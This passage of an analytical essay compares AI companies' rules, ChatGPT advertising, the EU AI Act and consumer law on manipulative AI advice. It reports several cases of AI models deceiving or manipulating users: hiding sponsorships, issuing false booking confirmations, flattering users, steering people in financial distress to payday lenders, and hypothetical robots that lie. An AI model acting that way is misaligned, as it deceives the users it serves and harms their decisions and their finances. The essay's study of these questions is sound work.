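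AI models do not always follow their developers' rules. OpenAI still describes its models as not yet fully reflecting the Spec, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). OpenAI tests them with prompts written by AI and reviewed by experts, and it has run a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. An outside test, *SpecEval* (2025), compared several developers' models with their makers' published rules and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. On the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so its models had evidently not been following the rule on flattery closely enough.

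### Anthropic's constitution and Google's framework

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on ranked rules than the Model Spec does and more on describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Mowshowitz thinks this contrast has since widened. The constitution is stricter than the Model Spec about honesty, however. Under it, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This explicitly rules out white lies and false impressions created by true statements or selective framing. Anthropic describes honesty as close to an absolute constraint, though it is not one of the few that the constitution sets.

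The constitution permits influence through evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. It forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It also includes a test similar to Bok's: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The reconnaissance robot would fail this test because its method might stop working if its partner knew about it.

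Under Claude's constitution, an operator may give Claude a different name and personality, limit it to certain tasks, or tell it to keep some information confidential, but may not turn it against its users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and never manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency. Because these protections belong to the user, the constitution is closer to the loyalty view than the Model Spec's rule on lying is.

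Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution and publishes its own tests of new models. In the outside tests by Wu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it suggested a sponsored alternative. But Anthropic released that model shortly before it published the constitution, so the result doesn't show how well later models follow the constitution.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is meant to manage severe risks from very capable models. In September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation to it. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google tests its own models for signs that they are approaching the threshold, and would have to review safeguards before releasing a model that reached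 it. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues on Gemini 3 Pro measure the kind of ability that the threshold concerns.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Google's Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Targeted or large-scale manipulation; lying, by default | Nearly all deception; exploiting weaknesses or biases | Nothing in a single conversation; it triggers safeguards above a threshold of ability |
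| White lies | Not to flatter; users can ask for other fictions | No | Not covered |
| What an operator may instruct | A great deal, but not an agenda posing as neutrality | Personas, limits and confidentiality, but nothing that turns the model against users | Not covered |
| Who checks | OpenAI, with some outside tests | Anthropic, with some outside tests | Google |

The framework would not apply to any of the three pieces of advice, because none involves harm on a severe scale. But it does address a danger that rules about individual answers could miss. A model might slightly shift the views of millions of people without making a plainly false statement in any one conversation.

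### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, starting with adults in the United States. Its stated rules are that advertisements do not influence answers, that it labels them clearly and keeps them separate from the answer, and that it does not sell users' conversations to advertisers. It also promised not to show advertisements near sensitive subjects such as health or politics.

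*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes how ChatGPT carried advertisements in May 2026. They could appear below answers for people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, but not on more expensive plans. Advertisers paid per view or per click, and OpenAI chose among them through an auction that gave weight to relevance. It could also use a person's past chats to select advertisements. Microsoft's Copilot also placed advertisements below the answer, and Google could place them within its AI Overviews. Anthropic promised that Claude would carry no advertisements or unrequested product placements. That promise covers only Anthropic's own service, so a booking site that runs on Claude can still earn commissions.

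Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT itself could not give the advice about the flight. The airline could buy a labelled box under the answer, but the answer would have to be the same as if it had paid nothing. Qiu and Mei express that comparison as a formula:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u is the user's preferences and c is the context. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends the product, or that the user selects it, with the commercial arrangement π in place. The second is the same probability without the arrangement. If an assistant recommends an airline in 20% of conversations without a deal and 30% with one, the deal's influence is 10 percentage points. For recommendations in ChatGPT, OpenAI in effect promises that this figure is zero.

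OpenAI could test the claim by running the same questions through systems trained and operated with and without the advertising business. Outsiders can see only the answers from the system with advertising. Qiu and Mei add that influence gets harder to detect as it moves from naming a product to framing a whole category, directing what the user does next, and shaping tastes over months. Published rules about labelling advertisements and separating them from answers deal mainly with naming products. A company could keep every advertisement separate from the assistant's answers and still train the assistant to make people slightly keener on shopping.

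The audit of shopping advice by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not test for that influence, but it did examine how the assistants present products. ChatGPT called a product the "best" in 73% of the answers that recommended anything, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. Asked the same question three times, each service used that label in some answers but not others for between 27% and 40% of questions, depending on the service. ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of the source websites they displayed.

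The audit also matters for checking a company's promises. Researchers usually test models through the programming interface, which is cheaper and easier to control. But when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to ChatGPT's public website and its programming interface moments apart, the two shared only 12% of their source websites. A test through the programming interface, like most experiments on sponsored advice, can therefore show what a model tends to do under given instructions, but not what ChatGPT's customers see. Their audit used logged-out sessions with no history, so it could not have detected advice that changes with what the assistant knows about a user.

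Outsiders may soon get better access to information about ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The designation requires OpenAI to assess risks to consumers, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if three elements are all present.

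The first condition is that the system uses subliminal methods, which people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". In its guidelines of February 2025, the Commission takes the view that, despite the word "purposefully", the ban can cover a system that nobody designed to mislead if it learned such techniques by itself, for example because they earned good ratings from people during training. The booking assistant that learned to issue false confirmations in the experiments by Williams and colleagues closely fits that description. The guidelines treat accidental errors more leniently, particularly if the provider has warned users about them.

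Next, the technique must "appreciably" impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decide something they would not otherwise have decided. The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so a regulator need not prove that anyone intended it. Proving the effect on one customer is difficult, because nobody knows what she would have done otherwise. It is easier to prove for a group. For example, the persuasive chatbots in the book experiment clearly changed many readers' decisions.

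The last element is that the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person or someone else. Under the guidelines, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends partly on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm.

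Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban also requires a distorted decision and significant harm, but it doesn't require a deceptive technique. Most models in the flight studies steered people with serious money problems to payday lenders when instructed to. An assistant that does this is much more likely to fall under this ban than one that sells an expensive flight to someone who can afford it.

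The Act's preamble allows common, lawful advertising. It also allows medical treatment that follows the law and professional standards, such as physical rehabilitation with the patient's explicit consent. The coach that exaggerates a patient's progress could therefore be lawful if she had agreed to it. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it would not restrict a reconnaissance robot that advises soldiers.

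### Consumer law in Europe and the United States

Ordinary consumer law covers much more commercial advice because it does not require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to mislead consumers in ways likely to change a decision about a purchase. Leaving out important information or hiding the commercial purpose of a message counts as misleading. The directive also treats some practices as unfair in every case, including giving consumers search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. A chatbot's recommendation may not count as a search result, but the general rule on omissions would still cover a hidden commission.

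In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. Omissions and half-truths can count. The test depends on how people are likely to understand the message, so the commission need not prove an intention to deceive, and the rule applies to software whether or not software can have intentions.

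Under the commission's guides on endorsements, an endorser should clearly disclose any connection with a seller that the audience would not expect, such as a payment. The guides were written about endorsements by people and organisations, so it is doubtful whether a chatbot that announces its "pick" counts as an endorser. That may not matter much, because the company running the chatbot is still subject to the general ban. In 2020, the commission took action against LendEDU, a website that presented its rankings of student loans and other financial products as objective while selling the higher places to lenders. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. An assistant that poses as an impartial travel adviser but favours whoever pays commission is doing much the same thing.

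Both systems rely heavily on disclosure, which is their main weakness. Much of the legal objection disappears once a company clearly discloses a payment, but the "Sponsored" labels that Salvi and colleagues tested left most of the chatbot's influence in place. A regulator could reply that a label isn't a clear disclosure if people don't connect it with the advice. That would be a sensible reading of the law, but it would require companies to test whether customers have understood.

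The EU has been planning a Digital Fairness Act to fill some of the gaps. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 on issues including manipulative design, addictive features and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses, and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would become law only after the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text, which commonly takes a year or more. Companies then usually get time to adapt.

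### The three pieces of advice

| Advice | Model Spec and constitution | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored flight at twice the price, commission hidden | Against both | Probably not banned, because the harm is too small | Probably unlawful in the EU and the US |
| False reassurance that protects the victim | Against the constitution; against the Spec unless someone with authority overrides the default | Not banned if no harm follows | Generally not covered, since nobody is selling anything |
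| True but selective mortgage comparison | Against both | Possibly banned, if the loss is large | Probably unlawful in the EU and the US |

The traveller loses €200, which is unlikely to count as significant harm. But on a €300,000 loan over 25 years, an interest rate of 4.5% instead of 4% would cost the borrower about €25,000 more. If the assistant left out the rate to earn a commission, a regulator could plausibly argue that it used a deceptive technique that distorted the borrower's decision and caused significant financial harm.

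Article 5 combines two of the ethical views. Its protection of informed decisions comes from the view that manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their judgement, but its requirement of significant harm is consequentialist. Google's threshold is even more consequentialist. Consumer law protects the decision itself, so the traveller has a complaint even if she can easily spare the money and enjoys the flight.

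The loyalty view has less support in law. If the booking site clearly discloses its commission, it may generally keep recommending the more expensive flight, whereas a loyal adviser would have to recommend the cheaper one. American investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty even when they use software, but no general rule imposes that duty on chatbots. The constitution's protections for users come closer to requiring loyalty. They forbid Claude from working against users, but don't require it to put users ahead of the operator in everything.

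In the rescue robot example, company rules are stricter than the law. The robot's lie leads the victim to keep still, which is what the victim needs, so Article 5 doesn't apply. Anthropic's constitution would still rule out the lie in nearly all circumstances. It would have the robot say something both true and calming instead, such as that help is on its way.

It is harder to say whether Article 5 would prohibit a civilian version of the reconnaissance robot. Its false advice makes a distrustful partner, who tends to do the opposite of what it recommends, less likely to face a threat unprotected. But sometimes the partner believes the robot and goes in without gear they would have worn if the robot had recommended it. If there is a threat inside, the deception causes the injury. Article 5 concerns harm from a decision the person would not otherwise have made, so a court could find that the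 robot breaks the law even though its policy makes injuries less common overall. A consequentialist would think that result wrong, but someone who thinks people are entitled to honest advice would say the law ought to recognise the injured partner's complaint.
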